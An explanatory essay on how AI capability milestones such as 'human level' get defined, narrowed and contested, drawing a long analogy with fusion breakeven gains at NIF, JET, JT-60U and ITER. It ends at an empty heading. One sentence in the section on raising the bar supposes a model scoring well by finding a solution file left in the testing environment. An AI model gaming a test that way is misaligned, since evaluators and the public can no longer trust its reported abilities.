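# How headline AI capability milestones get defined, narrowed and contested: lessons from fusion "breakeven"

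## What a capability milestone claims

A capability milestone is a public claim that an artificial intelligence (AI) system has reached a named threshold, such as a test score, parity with humans, or the solution of an open problem. Companies announce milestones when they release products, journalists turn them into headlines, and forecasters and governments use them to judge how fast the technology is moving. Each claim condenses the results of running a particular system on particular tasks under particular conditions. Someone has to make accounting choices about what to count when reducing those results to one number or sentence. Two honest people can make different choices about the same test run and publish claims that seem to contradict each other.

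For decades, fusion researchers have had several defensible ways to define their best-known milestone, "breakeven". It means that a reaction gives out as much energy as went in, but the definitions differ on what counts as energy going in. AI researchers face more choices of this sort, and most are harder for an outsider to spot.

### Models, agents, harnesses and benchmarks

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers (the weights) until it predicts well how a text continues, and then train it further to follow instructions and work through problems. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, notes that a model on its own has no memory between calls. It answers one prompt and stops. A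 model's answers also vary, so a user who asks the same question twice may get a right answer and then a wrong one.

An AI agent is a model plus software that lets it act. A coding agent, for example, reads a bug report, opens the relevant files, edits them, runs the program's tests and tries again if they fail. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, defines an agent in its guidance *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) as a system that uses tools, makes decisions in a loop and determines for itself how to accomplish a task.

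The harness is the software around the model, which sets the model's tools, its memory between steps and the wording of its prompts. Hugging Face's writers use "harness" only for the loop that calls the model and carries out its tool requests, and "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions, though they acknowledge that many people use "harness" for everything except the model. The broad sense is more useful for judging milestones because any part of that software can change a score. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, says that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the harness and the model together.

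A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and treated each one as a task and a metric that together stand in for a phenomenon. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer the problems, and the metric is whether each answer exactly matches the correct one.

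Headlines usually name the phenomenon, although the system only did the task, and the inference from one to the other is often weak. Among the benchmarks whose makers defined their phenomenon, Bean and colleagues judged 47.8% of the definitions contested, and fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks. (The review covers conference papers up to 2024, so it misses tests that companies publish without peer review.) Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at the research group Epoch AI, draws only a modest conclusion from a good score, that the model will generally solve similar tasks unless its developers trained it on the answers. His colleague Tom Adamczewski sees a problem even with that conclusion, because nobody can say exactly which tasks count as similar.

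### Eight questions about one invented claim

Suppose a company announces that "Model X reaches human level on test Y." Y is a programming exam with 100 problems, X solved 71 of them, and the people who took the exam averaged 70. The claim is defensible, but it leaves eight questions open, and a different answer to any of them could change the headline.

1. Which version of the model was it? Developers often release several versions under one family name, and the one that took the test may cost far more to run than the one most customers use. Settings matter as well. Higher "reasoning effort", meaning more computation on a problem before the model answers, generally raises both the score and the bill. The International Network's guidance adds that two providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities, and it tells evaluators to record the version, the provider and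 the settings.

2. What software surrounded it? A harness that engineers built with Y in mind might lift X from 71 to 85 with no change to the model, and a clumsy one might hold it at 50. Errors run both ways here. Evaluators who accept default settings can miss abilities that the model has. Evaluators who tune the prompts on the same questions that produce the final score will overstate them, a mistake that the International Network ranks among the most common and consequential. Its remedy is to set aside questions that nobody looks at until the tuning is over.

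3. How many attempts and how much money did it take? Suppose X has a 75% chance of solving a given problem on each try, and the tries are independent. With $k$ tries, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-0.75)^k$, and the chance that every try succeeds is $0.75^k$. For three tries that gives about 98% and about 42%. Anthropic's engineers call these measures pass@k and pass^k, and both have their uses. One success is enough when somebody can check the answer cheaply, as with a proof that a computer can verify. An agent that handles customers' refunds has to get it right every time. A reader who sees "98%" without the rule behind it can't tell which kind of system it describes. Cost raises the same issue, because a developer can often buy a higher score by paying for more tries.

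4. What help did people give? Someone may have chosen a problem that suited the model, split it into steps, pointed out a dead end, or thrown away bad answers before anyone began to count. On an exam with automatic marking the help sits mostly in the prompts and the harness. When the claim is that AI solved an open research problem, human help can be a large part of the story.

5. Which tasks made up the test? Y may carry a grand name and consist of short bug fixes. Exam questions also bring along the habits of the people who wrote them. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators: its authors pick numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high score would not predict how a model copes with large numbers. Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, can raise a score without any gain in ability.

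6. What was the pass mark? X beat the human average by one problem. Another author might have demanded the score of the best human, or required X to solve each problem nine times out of ten. The margin is also too small to mean much. On 100 problems, chance alone gives a score near 70% a standard error of about 4.5 points, so another 100 problems of the same kind could easily have put X at 66 or 76. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. In NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology warns that common ways of reporting can also run together different notions of performance.

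7. Which humans were the comparison? An average of 70 could come from professional programmers, from students, or from whoever answered an online advertisement. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, argue that "human-level" claims therefore depend on both the benchmark and the sample. The people's working conditions matter too, and authors seldom give them. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 reports on benchmarks for models that handle images: 49 gave a human baseline, and one of those stated a time limit. Under the reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), which covers tests of chemical and biological ability, evaluators should give the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were found, how long they had, and any differences between their test and the AI's. None of that settles who the right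 people are. One proposal, in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), is a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working with the same instructions and tools as the AI. Few of those adults can program, so X would tower over them on test Y and might still trail an ordinary professional.

8. Who did the measuring? Often it is the company that built the model, and often nobody else checks. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, gathered about 102,000 published results and found that for 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark, only one party, whether the developer or an outsider, had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores diverged by more than the 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. They also found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one detail that a person would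 need to rerun the test. That last figure sounds worse than it is, since the missing detail is often a minor setting such as the amount of randomness in the model's output. The direct comparison is more telling. On 180 pairings that both developers and outsiders had reported, the outsiders supplied on average 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers supplied none.

Missing answers don't show that anyone meant to mislead. A company that omits the number of attempts may simply be following custom. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, released in January 2026 as a draft for comment, said that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation were "only beginning to emerge". The omission still leaves the reader uninformed, and it can hurt the company too. If X had one attempt per problem and each human had three, "human level" understates X's performance.

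### Two kinds of narrowing

Claims tend to get narrower between the original ambition and the announcement. Some of that narrowing deserves suspicion and some deserves credit.

Redefining a goal makes it easier to claim success. Suppose an AI company had promised "human-level programming" for years, and everyone took the phrase to mean doing a professional's job. Its model then matches the average human score on a programming test, and the company declares the goal met, explaining that this is what it means by "human-level programming". The announcement sounds as impressive as the original promise, though the achievement is much smaller.

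Qualifying a claim makes it accurate. The same company could announce that X solved 71 of 100 short programming exercises in a named harness, with one attempt per problem, compared with an average of 70 for 40 professionals who had an hour each. This is a much smaller claim than "human-level programming", but it is better because readers can see what X did and how much of the original goal remains.

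The wording alone won't always separate the two, since "human level on test Y" could appear in either announcement. They differ in whether the original goal stays in view as something still unmet. Burnham keeps it in view by giving a benchmark a core goal and a stretch goal. For a benchmark of office work, the core goal might be evidence that AI can do self-contained digital tasks, and the stretch goal might be evidence that it can automate whole jobs. The problem arises when somebody reaches the core goal and announces it under the name of the stretch goal. The International Network advises evaluators to define precisely, and in advance, what they are measuring, partly because the definition then limits what they can claim afterwards. A definition that first appears on the day of the announcement doesn't limit claims in this way, and neither does a careful one in an appendix if the headline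 ignores it.

Critics can also raise a bar after a system has met it. A sceptic might call test Y a fair test of programming one year and, after system X passes it, say that Y never measured programming at all. New evidence sometimes justifies the change of mind. The questions may have leaked into the training data, or X may have found a solution file that someone left in the testing environment. Sometimes the test turns out to be a poorer stand-in than people had thought. Adamczewski says that in 2020 he would have expected AI that could answer advanced science questions to affect the economy and society much more than it did, and he attributes this partly to his own naivety about benchmarks. Burnham agrees that people expected too much of benchmarks, but thinks the old tests did pick out developments that mattered. Companies that shrink their goals overstate progress, and critics who treat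 every passed test as worthless make the opposite mistake. A fair critic concedes that the system cleared the old bar and fixes the new one before the next attempt.

Researchers call a benchmark "saturated" when leading systems score so high that it no longer separates them. Its makers or their rivals then replace it with a harder one. Romero and colleagues note that the old human baseline is of little use after that. Even if the new benchmark is well founded, someone has to test people on it before "human level" means anything there.

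### Why fusion is a useful comparison

Fusion's headline result is a ratio, which makes its accounting choices easy to see. The numerator is the energy that the fusion reactions release. The denominator can be the energy that the fuel absorbed, the heating energy that reached the plasma or target, or the electricity that the equipment drew from the grid, so the same experiment can come out above 1 by one measure and far below 1 by another. All of these quantities are in joules, so anyone who has the figures can convert one claim into another and see exactly why they differ. AI results seldom allow this, because attempts, dollars and hints from human experts have no common unit, and a phrase like "human level" specifies none of them. The comparison is also limited because fusion has a clear end goal, a power plant that produces more electricity than it uses, and "human level" has no equivalent.

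## How fusion gain depends on which energy is counted

Fusion joins two light atomic nuclei into a heavier one and releases energy. The easiest reaction to start uses deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, which fuse into a helium nucleus and a neutron. Nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so they fuse only if they collide at high speed. The fuel must therefore be extremely hot, and heating it takes energy. At these temperatures it is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have separated from the nuclei, and it cools quickly by emitting x-rays and conducting heat to its surroundings. Gain is the energy that fusion releases divided by the energy used to produce it.

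The neutron from each fusion reaction escapes with about four-fifths of the released energy, which a power plant would use to raise steam. The helium nucleus mostly stays in the plasma and heats the fuel further with the rest. If this self-heating exceeds all energy losses, the plasma ignites, and its temperature climbs until the fuel flies apart or burns up.

Physicists have two main ways of keeping the fuel together long enough to fuse. Magnetic confinement machines, chiefly ring-shaped tokamaks, hold a thin plasma in magnetic fields while particle beams or radio waves heat it. Inertial confinement crushes a tiny capsule so fast that the fuel burns before it can expand. The National Ignition Facility (NIF) at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California does this by firing 192 laser beams into a metal cylinder about a centimetre long, called a hohlraum, which turns the light into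 x-rays. The x-rays blast away the surface of a two-millimetre capsule inside, making the rest implode.

### Four gains

Each step between the power socket and the fuel wastes energy, and the various gains differ in how many of those steps they charge for. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, give the formulas. Suppose a machine draws electrical power $P_{in}$. A fraction $\eta_E$ of it becomes heating power that reaches the plasma or target, so $P_{ext}=\eta_E P_{in}$. The fuel absorbs a fraction $\eta_{abs}$ of that, so $P_{abs}=\eta_{abs}P_{ext}$. If fusion then releases power $P_F$, the first three gains are

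$$Q_{fuel}=\frac{P_F}{P_{abs}},\qquad Q_{sci}=\frac{P_F}{P_{ext}}=\eta_{abs}Q_{fuel},\qquad Q_{wp}=\frac{P_F}{P_{in}}=\eta_E Q_{sci}.$$

Fusion gain can mean fuel gain, scientific gain or wall-plug gain, depending on which energy is counted. Laser researchers usually call scientific gain "target gain". For a machine that works in single pulses, gain is calculated from energies instead of powers.

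Engineering gain applies to a plant that makes electricity. The plant collects the fusion energy and also the heating energy, which ends up as heat too, and turns a fraction $\eta_{elec}$ of the total into electricity. It then feeds $P_{in}$ back to run itself and sells the remainder. Dividing what it sells by what it feeds back gives

$$Q_{eng}=\eta_{elec}\,\eta_E\,(Q_{sci}+1)-1.$$

A plant that generates just enough electricity to run itself has an engineering gain of 0, and one that sells as much electricity as it uses to run itself has a gain of 1.

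How much the choice of ratio matters depends on the kind of machine. For magnetic confinement, Wurzel and Hsu give typical values of 0.7 for $\eta_E$ and 0.9 for $\eta_{abs}$. Fuel gain and scientific gain are so close in this case that researchers write "Q" for either. For a laser plant with a hohlraum, the values are about 0.1 and 0.009, which makes the fuel gain more than a hundred times the scientific gain. The OMEGA laser at the University of Rochester fires directly at the capsule. In its 2021 experiments, fusion released more energy than the hot centre of the fuel contained, which counts as a fuel gain above 1. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) gives the scientific gain as 0.02.

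### The NIF shot of 5 December 2022

On that date NIF fired 2.05 megajoules (MJ) of laser light at a target, and fusion released 3.15 MJ. The scientific gain was $3.15/2.05\approx1.54$, the first above 1 in any controlled fusion experiment. (*Achievement of target gain larger than unity in an inertial fusion experiment*, the peer-reviewed paper on the shot, has the yield as 3.1 MJ and the gain as 1.5.)

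Mark Herrmann, who directed Livermore's weapons physics programme, said at the panel after the announcement that the shot drew about 300 MJ from the grid (Rev, *Nuclear Fusion Breakthrough Panel Discussion Transcript*, 2022). That puts the wall-plug gain at $3.15/300\approx0.0105$, or about 1%. Annie Kritcher, the shot's principal designer, gave a range of 300 to 400 MJ in her slides, *Achieving target gain 1.5 in fusion experiments at the NIF* (2023), and the upper end would lower the gain to about 0.008. Her slides also include estimates for the inner stages.

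| Energy counted as input | Amount | Ratio | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity from the grid | about 300 MJ | wall-plug gain | about 0.01 |
| Laser light reaching the target | 2.05 MJ | scientific (target) gain | 1.54 |
| X-ray energy absorbed by the capsule | 0.15–0.25 MJ | capsule gain | about 12 |
| Kinetic energy of the imploding fuel | 0.010–0.015 MJ | fuel gain | over 250 |

The output is 3.15 MJ in every row, but the largest gain is more than 20,000 times the smallest because the input differs. Most of the energy is lost before any light reaches the target. The lasers turned about 0.7% of the electricity into ultraviolet light. NIF first makes infrared light, and some of the loss comes from converting it to ultraviolet. A Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory fact sheet lists 4.2 MJ of infrared but only 1.8 MJ of ultraviolet at full power.

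NIF has no equipment for generating electricity, but an ordinary steam cycle would convert about 40% of the heat. Applied to the fusion energy alone, that would yield 1.26 MJ of electricity. Wurzel and Hsu also count the laser energy as recoverable heat, which raises the yield to $0.4\times(3.15+2.05)\approx2.1$ MJ. The plant would have used 300 MJ to get 2.1 MJ back, an engineering gain of about −0.99. With lasers this inefficient, the target would need a scientific gain of roughly 146 for the wall-plug gain to reach 1, and roughly 365 for the plant to power itself.

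NIF's best shot since then, on 7 April 2025, released 8.6 MJ from 2.08 MJ of laser light, a target gain of 4.13 (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2026). If the lasers again drew about 300 MJ, the wall-plug gain was still just under 0.03.

Even a named ratio can mislead, because writers don't agree on the names. The Breakthrough Institute's *Fusion Breakeven Is a Science Breakthrough* uses "engineering gain" for the 0.0105 that Wurzel and Hsu would call wall-plug gain. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of the Prospects for Inertial Fusion Energy* (2013) defines "engineering Q" as all the electricity a plant makes divided by the amount it feeds back. This is always one higher than Wurzel and Hsu's engineering gain, so a plant that makes just enough electricity to run itself has a value of 1 under the Council's definition and 0 under theirs.

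### Two gains for the August 2021 shot

Sixteen months earlier, on 8 August 2021, NIF had released 1.37 MJ from about 1.92 MJ of laser light. *Lawson Criterion for Ignition Exceeded in an Inertial Fusion Experiment* (Abu-Shawareb, Acree and Adams, 2022) reports a target gain of 0.72 and a capsule gain of 5.8 for this shot. Capsule gain is the fusion energy divided by the x-ray energy the capsule absorbed, which works out to about 0.24 MJ, or an eighth of the laser energy. Most of the rest never reached the capsule, largely because the capsule is small compared with the hohlraum around it.

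Both numbers are correct and useful. Capsule gain measures how well the implosion and burn went once the energy had arrived. The shot was the first in inertial fusion to achieve a capsule gain above 1, and the two strong shots earlier that year had reached only 0.75 and 0.69. Target gain also counts the energy lost in the hohlraum, which any power plant of this design would have to supply on every shot. The evidence for target gain is firmer, because instruments measured both the laser energy and the yield, whereas the team estimated the energy absorbed by the capsule from computer simulations run after the shot.

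Abu-Shawareb and colleagues reported and defined both gains in their abstract, and wrote that scientific breakeven "has not yet been achieved". They added that even a target gain above 1 would not mean net energy, because the laser facility consumes far more energy than it delivers to the target. A reader who saw only the 5.8 figure could reasonably have concluded that NIF had passed breakeven well over a year before it did.

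### What a power plant needs

Wurzel and Hsu's rule of thumb is that the scientific gain multiplied by the heating efficiency $\eta_E$ should be at least 10. With a 40% steam cycle, that gives an engineering gain of about 3, so the plant sells three units of electricity for each one it feeds back. Magnetic machines should turn at least half of their electricity into heating, which gives a required scientific gain of $10/0.5=20$. Lasers suited to a power plant might convert only a tenth, and that difference alone raises the required gain fivefold, to $10/0.1=100$.

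These thresholds include a margin for selling power. On the same assumptions, the magnetic plant would need a scientific gain of 4 just to power itself, and the laser plant would need 24. The National Research Council set higher targets. It assumed that a viable plant feeds back only a tenth of its output, which requires a gain of 150 with a 15% efficient laser or 320 with a 7% efficient one. In Cartlidge (2022), *National Ignition Facility's laser-fusion milestone ignites debate*, Michael Campbell, a veteran of laser fusion who led NIF's construction until 1999, put commercially relevant gains at 50 to 100. So "roughly 100" is a reasonable middle figure for lasers, but it depends on the laser's efficiency and on how much of its output a plant can use itself and remain viable.

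In principle, a plant could sell electricity with a scientific gain below 1. If it turned 90% of its electricity into heating and recovered 95% of all the energy leaving the plasma as electricity, a scientific gain of 0.5 would give an engineering gain of about 0.3, because most of the heating energy would be recovered and reused. No steam cycle comes near 95%. Designs that aim for very high recovery rely on other fuels, which release most of their energy in charged particles that a machine might convert directly to electricity, but those fuels are much harder to burn. Scientific breakeven is therefore not strictly necessary for a working plant, and it is not enough for one either.

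Gain also doesn't measure how often a facility can fire. The National Research Council calculated that a one-gigawatt plant would have to ignite a 200 MJ target about 12 times a second, and that each target would produce about a dollar's worth of electricity. NIF can fire at most a few such shots a day.

### Why the triple product is not a gain

Gain was a poor way to track progress while every experiment sat far below breakeven, so researchers often quoted the triple product instead. It multiplies the density of the fuel $n$, its temperature $T$ and its energy confinement time $\tau_E$, which measures how long the plasma takes to lose its heat. A higher product generally means a machine is closer to breakeven, and one number makes it easy to plot decades of experiments on a single chart. But no fixed rule turns that number into a gain. For a steady magnetic plasma, Wurzel and Hsu derive

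$$nT\tau_E=\frac{3T^2}{\left(f_c+1/Q_{fuel}\right)\langle\sigma v\rangle\,\varepsilon_F/4-C_B\sqrt{T}}.$$

Here $f_c$ is the share of fusion energy that charged particles carry, $\varepsilon_F$ is the energy per reaction, and the term with $C_B$ accounts for heat lost as x-rays. The quantity $\langle\sigma v\rangle$ measures how readily the nuclei fuse, and it depends steeply on temperature. Temperature therefore appears on both sides of the equation, so the same triple product gives different gains at different temperatures. A fuel gain of 1 takes a triple product of $4.6\times10^{20}$ keV·s/m³ at a temperature of 14 kiloelectronvolts (keV), but about $6.5\times10^{20}$ at 26 keV, where 1 keV is about 11.6 million degrees. An experimenter can trade density for confinement time without changing the gain, but can't trade either for temperature.

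In real machines, a higher triple product has not always meant a higher gain. The Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor at Princeton set the triple-product record for tokamaks in 1996, with ions hotter than 40 keV. The Joint European Torus in Britain reached the highest scientific gain of any tokamak, 0.64, in 1997 without breaking that record. MagLIF, an experiment at Sandia National Laboratories, has since reached the triple product that marks a gain of 1 on Wurzel and Hsu's chart. But that line is drawn for a temperature of about 20 keV, and MagLIF's fuel was at 2.6 keV, too cold for fusion heating to offset even the x-ray losses. At NIF, among the highest-gain shots, the triple product falls as gain rises, because a stronger burn blows the fuel apart sooner.

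Wurzel and Hsu warn that advocates of a fusion concept, especially in unpublished material, sometimes inflate their results by using the pulse length where the formula calls for the energy confinement time. For a plasma that lasts a second but loses its heat every millisecond, this overstates the confinement time by a factor of a thousand.

### The case for scientific gain

A gain of 1.5 is far from what a working plant needs, but fusion researchers built their main milestone around scientific gain because it isolates the physics. Scientific gain counts laser light that bounces off the target and beams that pass straight through the plasma as energy input, since these losses come with the approach itself. Fuel gain leaves them out and can make a poor approach look good. Wall-plug gain adds the inefficiency of the power supply, which engineers may be able to fix without learning anything new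 about plasmas. Wurzel and Hsu therefore treat scientific gain as the better guide to how much physics risk remains.

The laboratory uses NIF mainly to study nuclear weapons without test explosions, and Herrmann told the panel that the laser "wasn't designed to be efficient". The Breakthrough Institute estimates that modern solid-state lasers could be 10 to 20 times as efficient. If one of them could deliver the same pulse with the same precision, repeating the 2022 shot with it would give a wall-plug gain of 0.1 to 0.2, with no change in the fusion itself. The 1% figure alone is therefore a poor way to judge laser fusion, because it largely reflects the efficiency of 1990s lasers.

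This defence supports only a claim about physics. An AI result that required very expensive computing has a similar defence if the claim is that a machine can do the task at all, but a much weaker one if the claim is that the machine is ready for use. Wurzel and Hsu make this distinction for fusion, reserving the phrase "Kitty Hawk moment", after the Wright brothers' first flight, for a wall-plug gain of 1. With the same hypothetical lasers, the April 2025 shot would have reached a wall-plug gain of about 0.3 to 0.6.

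## How breakeven announcements were worded, 1997 to 2026

Readers misunderstood the breakeven announcements of the past three decades mostly because they assumed a different denominator from the one the announcers used. Almost none of the announcements contained a false number.

### Tokamak records in the 1990s

On 22 September 1997 the Joint European Torus (JET), a tokamak in Oxfordshire, produced 12.9 megawatts (MW) of fusion power, 60% of the input power. Physics World's *JET sets fusion record* described the machine as "more than halfway to breakeven". Another shot in the same series reached 16.1 MW, and people still quote different figures for its gain.

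Keilhacker and Watkins (1998) reported two gains for that shot on behalf of the JET team in *JET Experiments in Deuterium-Tritium*. Dividing the fusion power by all the heating power, about 26 MW, gives 0.62. But the plasma was still warming up when fusion power peaked, so roughly 9 MW of the heating was adding to the plasma's stored energy instead of replacing losses. Excluding those 9 MW gives 0.94 ± 0.17, which the team described as the gain a similar plasma would have if held steady. Nobody could hold it steady, and fusion power stayed above 10 MW for only 0.7 seconds before an instability at the plasma's edge ended the run. A steadier shot in the same campaign lasted 3.5 seconds with a gain of 0.18.

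Most popular accounts give the gain as 0.67, which is 16 MW divided by 24 MW, rather than 0.62 or 0.94. Physics Today's *JET experiment aims to reach breakeven point in nuclear fusion* (2014) uses those inputs and rounds the result to 0.7. A later Physics World article gives 25 MW and 0.64. In Keilhacker and Watkins's article, 24 MW is the heating power of the steadier shot, so the popular figure may come from confusing two shots. The same Physics World article credits a single shot with both the 16 MW peak and a record 22 megajoules (MJ) of fusion energy, but the JET team reported these from two different shots. The errors are small, since every version of the ordinary gain is between 0.6 and 0.7, but the popular figure for the best-known tokamak result doesn't appear in the team's own article.

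In Japan, the team running the JT-60U tokamak announced a gain above 1 using only deuterium, which fuses far less readily than a mix of deuterium and tritium. The team calculated how much power the same plasma would have released with a half-and-half mix, and divided that by the heating power. QST's *JT-60U Achieved Optimized Negative Magnetic Shear Discharges with QDT > 1* (1996), a bulletin from the research institute that now keeps the team's reports, put this "equivalent" gain at 1.05 and described the plasma as satisfying "the break-even plasma condition". QST's *JT-60U Reaches 1.25 of Equivalent Fusion Power Gain* (1998) reported 15 shots above 1.

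JET's experiments confirmed a calculation that a deuterium–tritium plasma produces 210 times as much fusion power as a pure deuterium one. If roughly the same factor held in JT-60U, the machine actually released fusion power equal to about 0.6% of its heating power.

The 1.25 is still useful. It measures how well the machine confined its plasma, a laboratory can obtain it without handling radioactive fuel, and JET's tests support the conversion behind it. But it is a forecast of an experiment that nobody ran. JET's researchers had similarly forecast 1.14 from a deuterium shot. With tritium in 1997, they measured 0.94 on the closest comparable definition and 0.62 on the ordinary one, although the plasmas differed, so this was not a clean test of the method. Wurzel and Hsu's chart of scientific gain over time includes only fusion energy or power that an experiment actually released, which excludes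 the Japanese figure.

### NIF and "scientific breakeven" in 2013

The National Ignition Facility missed its 2012 target for ignition. On 28 September 2013 it fired a shot that released about 14 kilojoules, 75% more than its previous best. The next day its director, Ed Moses, called the result "scientific breakeven" in a memo to partner laboratories, quoted in *Fusion "Breakthrough" at NIF?* (Clery, 2013). The lasers had delivered 1.8 megajoules to the target, so the scientific gain was 0.0078.

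Moses had counted only the energy that reached the fuel. Betti and McCrory (2013), in *The significance of the latest NIF results*, put that at about 10 kJ, which makes the fuel gain 1.4. Clery was trying to correct the hype but gave a different denominator, the x-ray energy that the capsule absorbed. FuseNet, a European fusion education network, put this much larger quantity at up to 220 kJ. NIF didn't get more energy out than the capsule absorbed until August 2021.

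*Scientific Breakeven for Fusion Energy*, an unsigned note on a fusion website hosted at Princeton, objected to the name "scientific breakeven". It cites a 1972 definition of gain, by John Nuckolls of Livermore and his colleagues, as fusion energy divided by laser energy. It also cites a 1974 review, a paper by Livermore's H. G. Ahlstrom, and a National Academies report published in 2013, all of which defined breakeven by the same ratio. The most awkward example is Moses's own 2007 status report on NIF, which linked "scientific breakeven" to getting more energy out than the laser pulse contained. Six years later he used the term for a ratio with a denominator about 180 times smaller. This kind of narrowing deserves suspicion because it applies the same name to a smaller achievement.

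Betti and McCrory thought the shot's self-heating mattered more to laser fusion scientists than its energy balance did. They compared laser fusion to a petrol engine, in which compression creates a hot spark that must then ignite the rest of the fuel. In this shot the spark received about 5 kJ and, for the first time, grew much stronger on its own before it went out. It kept about 15% of the energy its reactions released, and this self-heating probably caused half of all the reactions. Michael Campbell, a former director of NIF, told Clery that the shot was "a good experiment" but worried about overhyping each step.

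The BBC accurately reported that the fusion energy had exceeded the energy that the fuel absorbed. Physics Today's *Confusion plagues fusion news from the National Ignition Facility in California* (2013) traces how other outlets reported the result. *National Journal* wrote that the target had given out more energy than it "received from a massive laser array". An Engineering.com headline announced that a "fusion reaction produces net energy". Fox News had the ratio wrong near the top of its article and right further down. NBC, the *Telegraph* and Ars Technica got it right. A US government shutdown had closed the laboratory's press office that week, so reporters could not check with it, but the wording was also easy to misread. Most people who read that a reaction gave out more energy than it took in will think of the energy supplied to run the experiment, but the BBC was describing the much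 smaller amount that the fuel absorbed.

### ITER's "500 MW from 50 MW"

ITER, a much larger tokamak under construction in southern France, is designed to produce 500 MW of fusion power from 50 MW of heating, a scientific gain of 10. For years its website described this as a tenfold return on energy and called the 50 MW "input power". Physicists knew that this meant the heating that reaches the plasma, but a politician or a taxpayer could easily take it for the power the site draws from the grid.

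Steven Krivit, a journalist who runs the website New Energy Times, challenged ITER's wording in October 2017. He estimated that the whole installation would draw about 300 MW of electricity during a full-power pulse, for a wall-plug gain of about 1.7. ITER will have no turbines, but an ordinary steam cycle would turn its 550 MW of fusion and heating power into about 220 MW of electricity, less than the site would use. Within weeks, ITER's staff changed the text to describe the 50 MW as "input heating power".

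Adding one word fixed the sentence without changing the goal. This shows that such corrections are easy to make, but that the people best placed to make them may not notice they are needed. ITER's *The DT shots heard around the world*, a history of tritium experiments, is less precise. It defines breakeven as the point where fusion power equals "the power invested", which again doesn't specify what power is counted.

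### Two meanings of ignition, 2021 and 2022

Plasma physicists use "ignition" to mean that fusion heats the fuel faster than the fuel loses energy. In a 1997 review of the plans for NIF, the research arm of the US National Academies defined it more simply, as fusion energy exceeding the laser energy delivered to the target, which is the same as scientific breakeven. The NIF shot of August 2021 met the physicists' definition but, with a target gain of 0.72, not the academies'.

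Livermore's description of that shot changed over the following year. At first, in a statement carried by R&D World, the laboratory placed its researchers "at the threshold of fusion ignition". In its annual report, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2022) cited the academies' definition and put the yield at "about 70 percent of that goal". By the first anniversary, *Three papers highlight results of record 1.3 megajoule yield experiment* (2022) placed the researchers "at the threshold of fusion gain and achieving scientific ignition". The team had by then analyzed the shot further and shown in a peer-reviewed paper that the plasma met nine versions of the Lawson criterion, the standard test for self-heating.

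Omar Hurricane, chief scientist of Livermore's fusion programme, told Cartlidge that this showed ignition "without ambiguity", and that the physics definition was the one that counted. He called the eventual passing of breakeven "the next public relations event". He had a point, since nothing special happens in a plasma when the gain passes 1. Shots at 0.9 and 1.1 behave in much the same way, whereas runaway self-heating changes a plasma's behaviour greatly. But the team couldn't yet repeat the result, and follow-up shots over about three months yielded between less than a fifth and around half as much energy.

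Cartlidge's own article shows how easy it is to name the wrong denominator. It opens with the reaction giving off "over 70% of the energy used to power the laser", but the 70% is a share of the energy in the laser light. The electricity that powered the laser was more than a hundred times greater than that. Later in the article, Hurricane puts the laser's efficiency at less than 1%.

The academies' definition was useful in this period because an outside body had written it long before anyone at Livermore had a result to announce. The laboratory had a respectable argument that it had achieved ignition in 2021, and it made that argument, but it also had to report that the result fell short of the official goal. When the shot of December 2022 passed that goal, the US Department of Energy announced "scientific energy breakeven", which it defined as more fusion energy than the laser energy used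 to drive the experiment. Nobody seriously disputed that the shot had met the definition. Critics argued about how much the result mattered, whereas in 2013 they had argued about which threshold counted.

### What the fixed definition didn't control

The academies had defined "ignition", but journalists could still call the same result "net energy gain". Krivit objected again. WHYY's *Why the nuclear fusion ‘net energy gain’ is more hype than breakthrough* reports that he and a scientist who wrote to him considered the "breakthrough" a scam, though neither objected to the experiment itself. "Scam" is too strong, since the officials had stated which energy they counted, and at the panel that followed, the head of Livermore's weapons physics programme volunteered that 300 MJ had been drawn from the grid. But "net" usually means after subtracting everything put in, so it's understandable that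 readers took it that way.

TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026) gives a different electricity figure for the same shot, 422 MJ, which would lower the wall-plug gain from about 0.0105 to 0.0075. Both gains are far below 1, so the disagreement matters less than whether gain is calculated from laser light or electricity.

Scientists and press officers have also become looser about the input as ignition has become routine. Gibson (2025), in *Collaboration achieves fusion ignition*, an article from Los Alamos National Laboratory, defines ignition as the point when a reaction generates more energy than "is needed to spark the reaction". That could mean the laser light, the x-rays or the few kilojoules in the hot centre of the fuel. Evangelista (2026), in Livermore's *NIF and JLF User Groups Celebrate Milestones and New Capabilities*,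 writes that the output "exceeds the energy input", without specifying which input. Kim Budil, the laboratory's director, was more careful in a talk that June, when she described an experiment that produced more fusion energy "than the laser energy required to drive that experiment" (transcript, Council on Foreign Relations, *Science Fair Series*, 2026). Because she named the input, a listener can look up the figure.

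### JET's energy records

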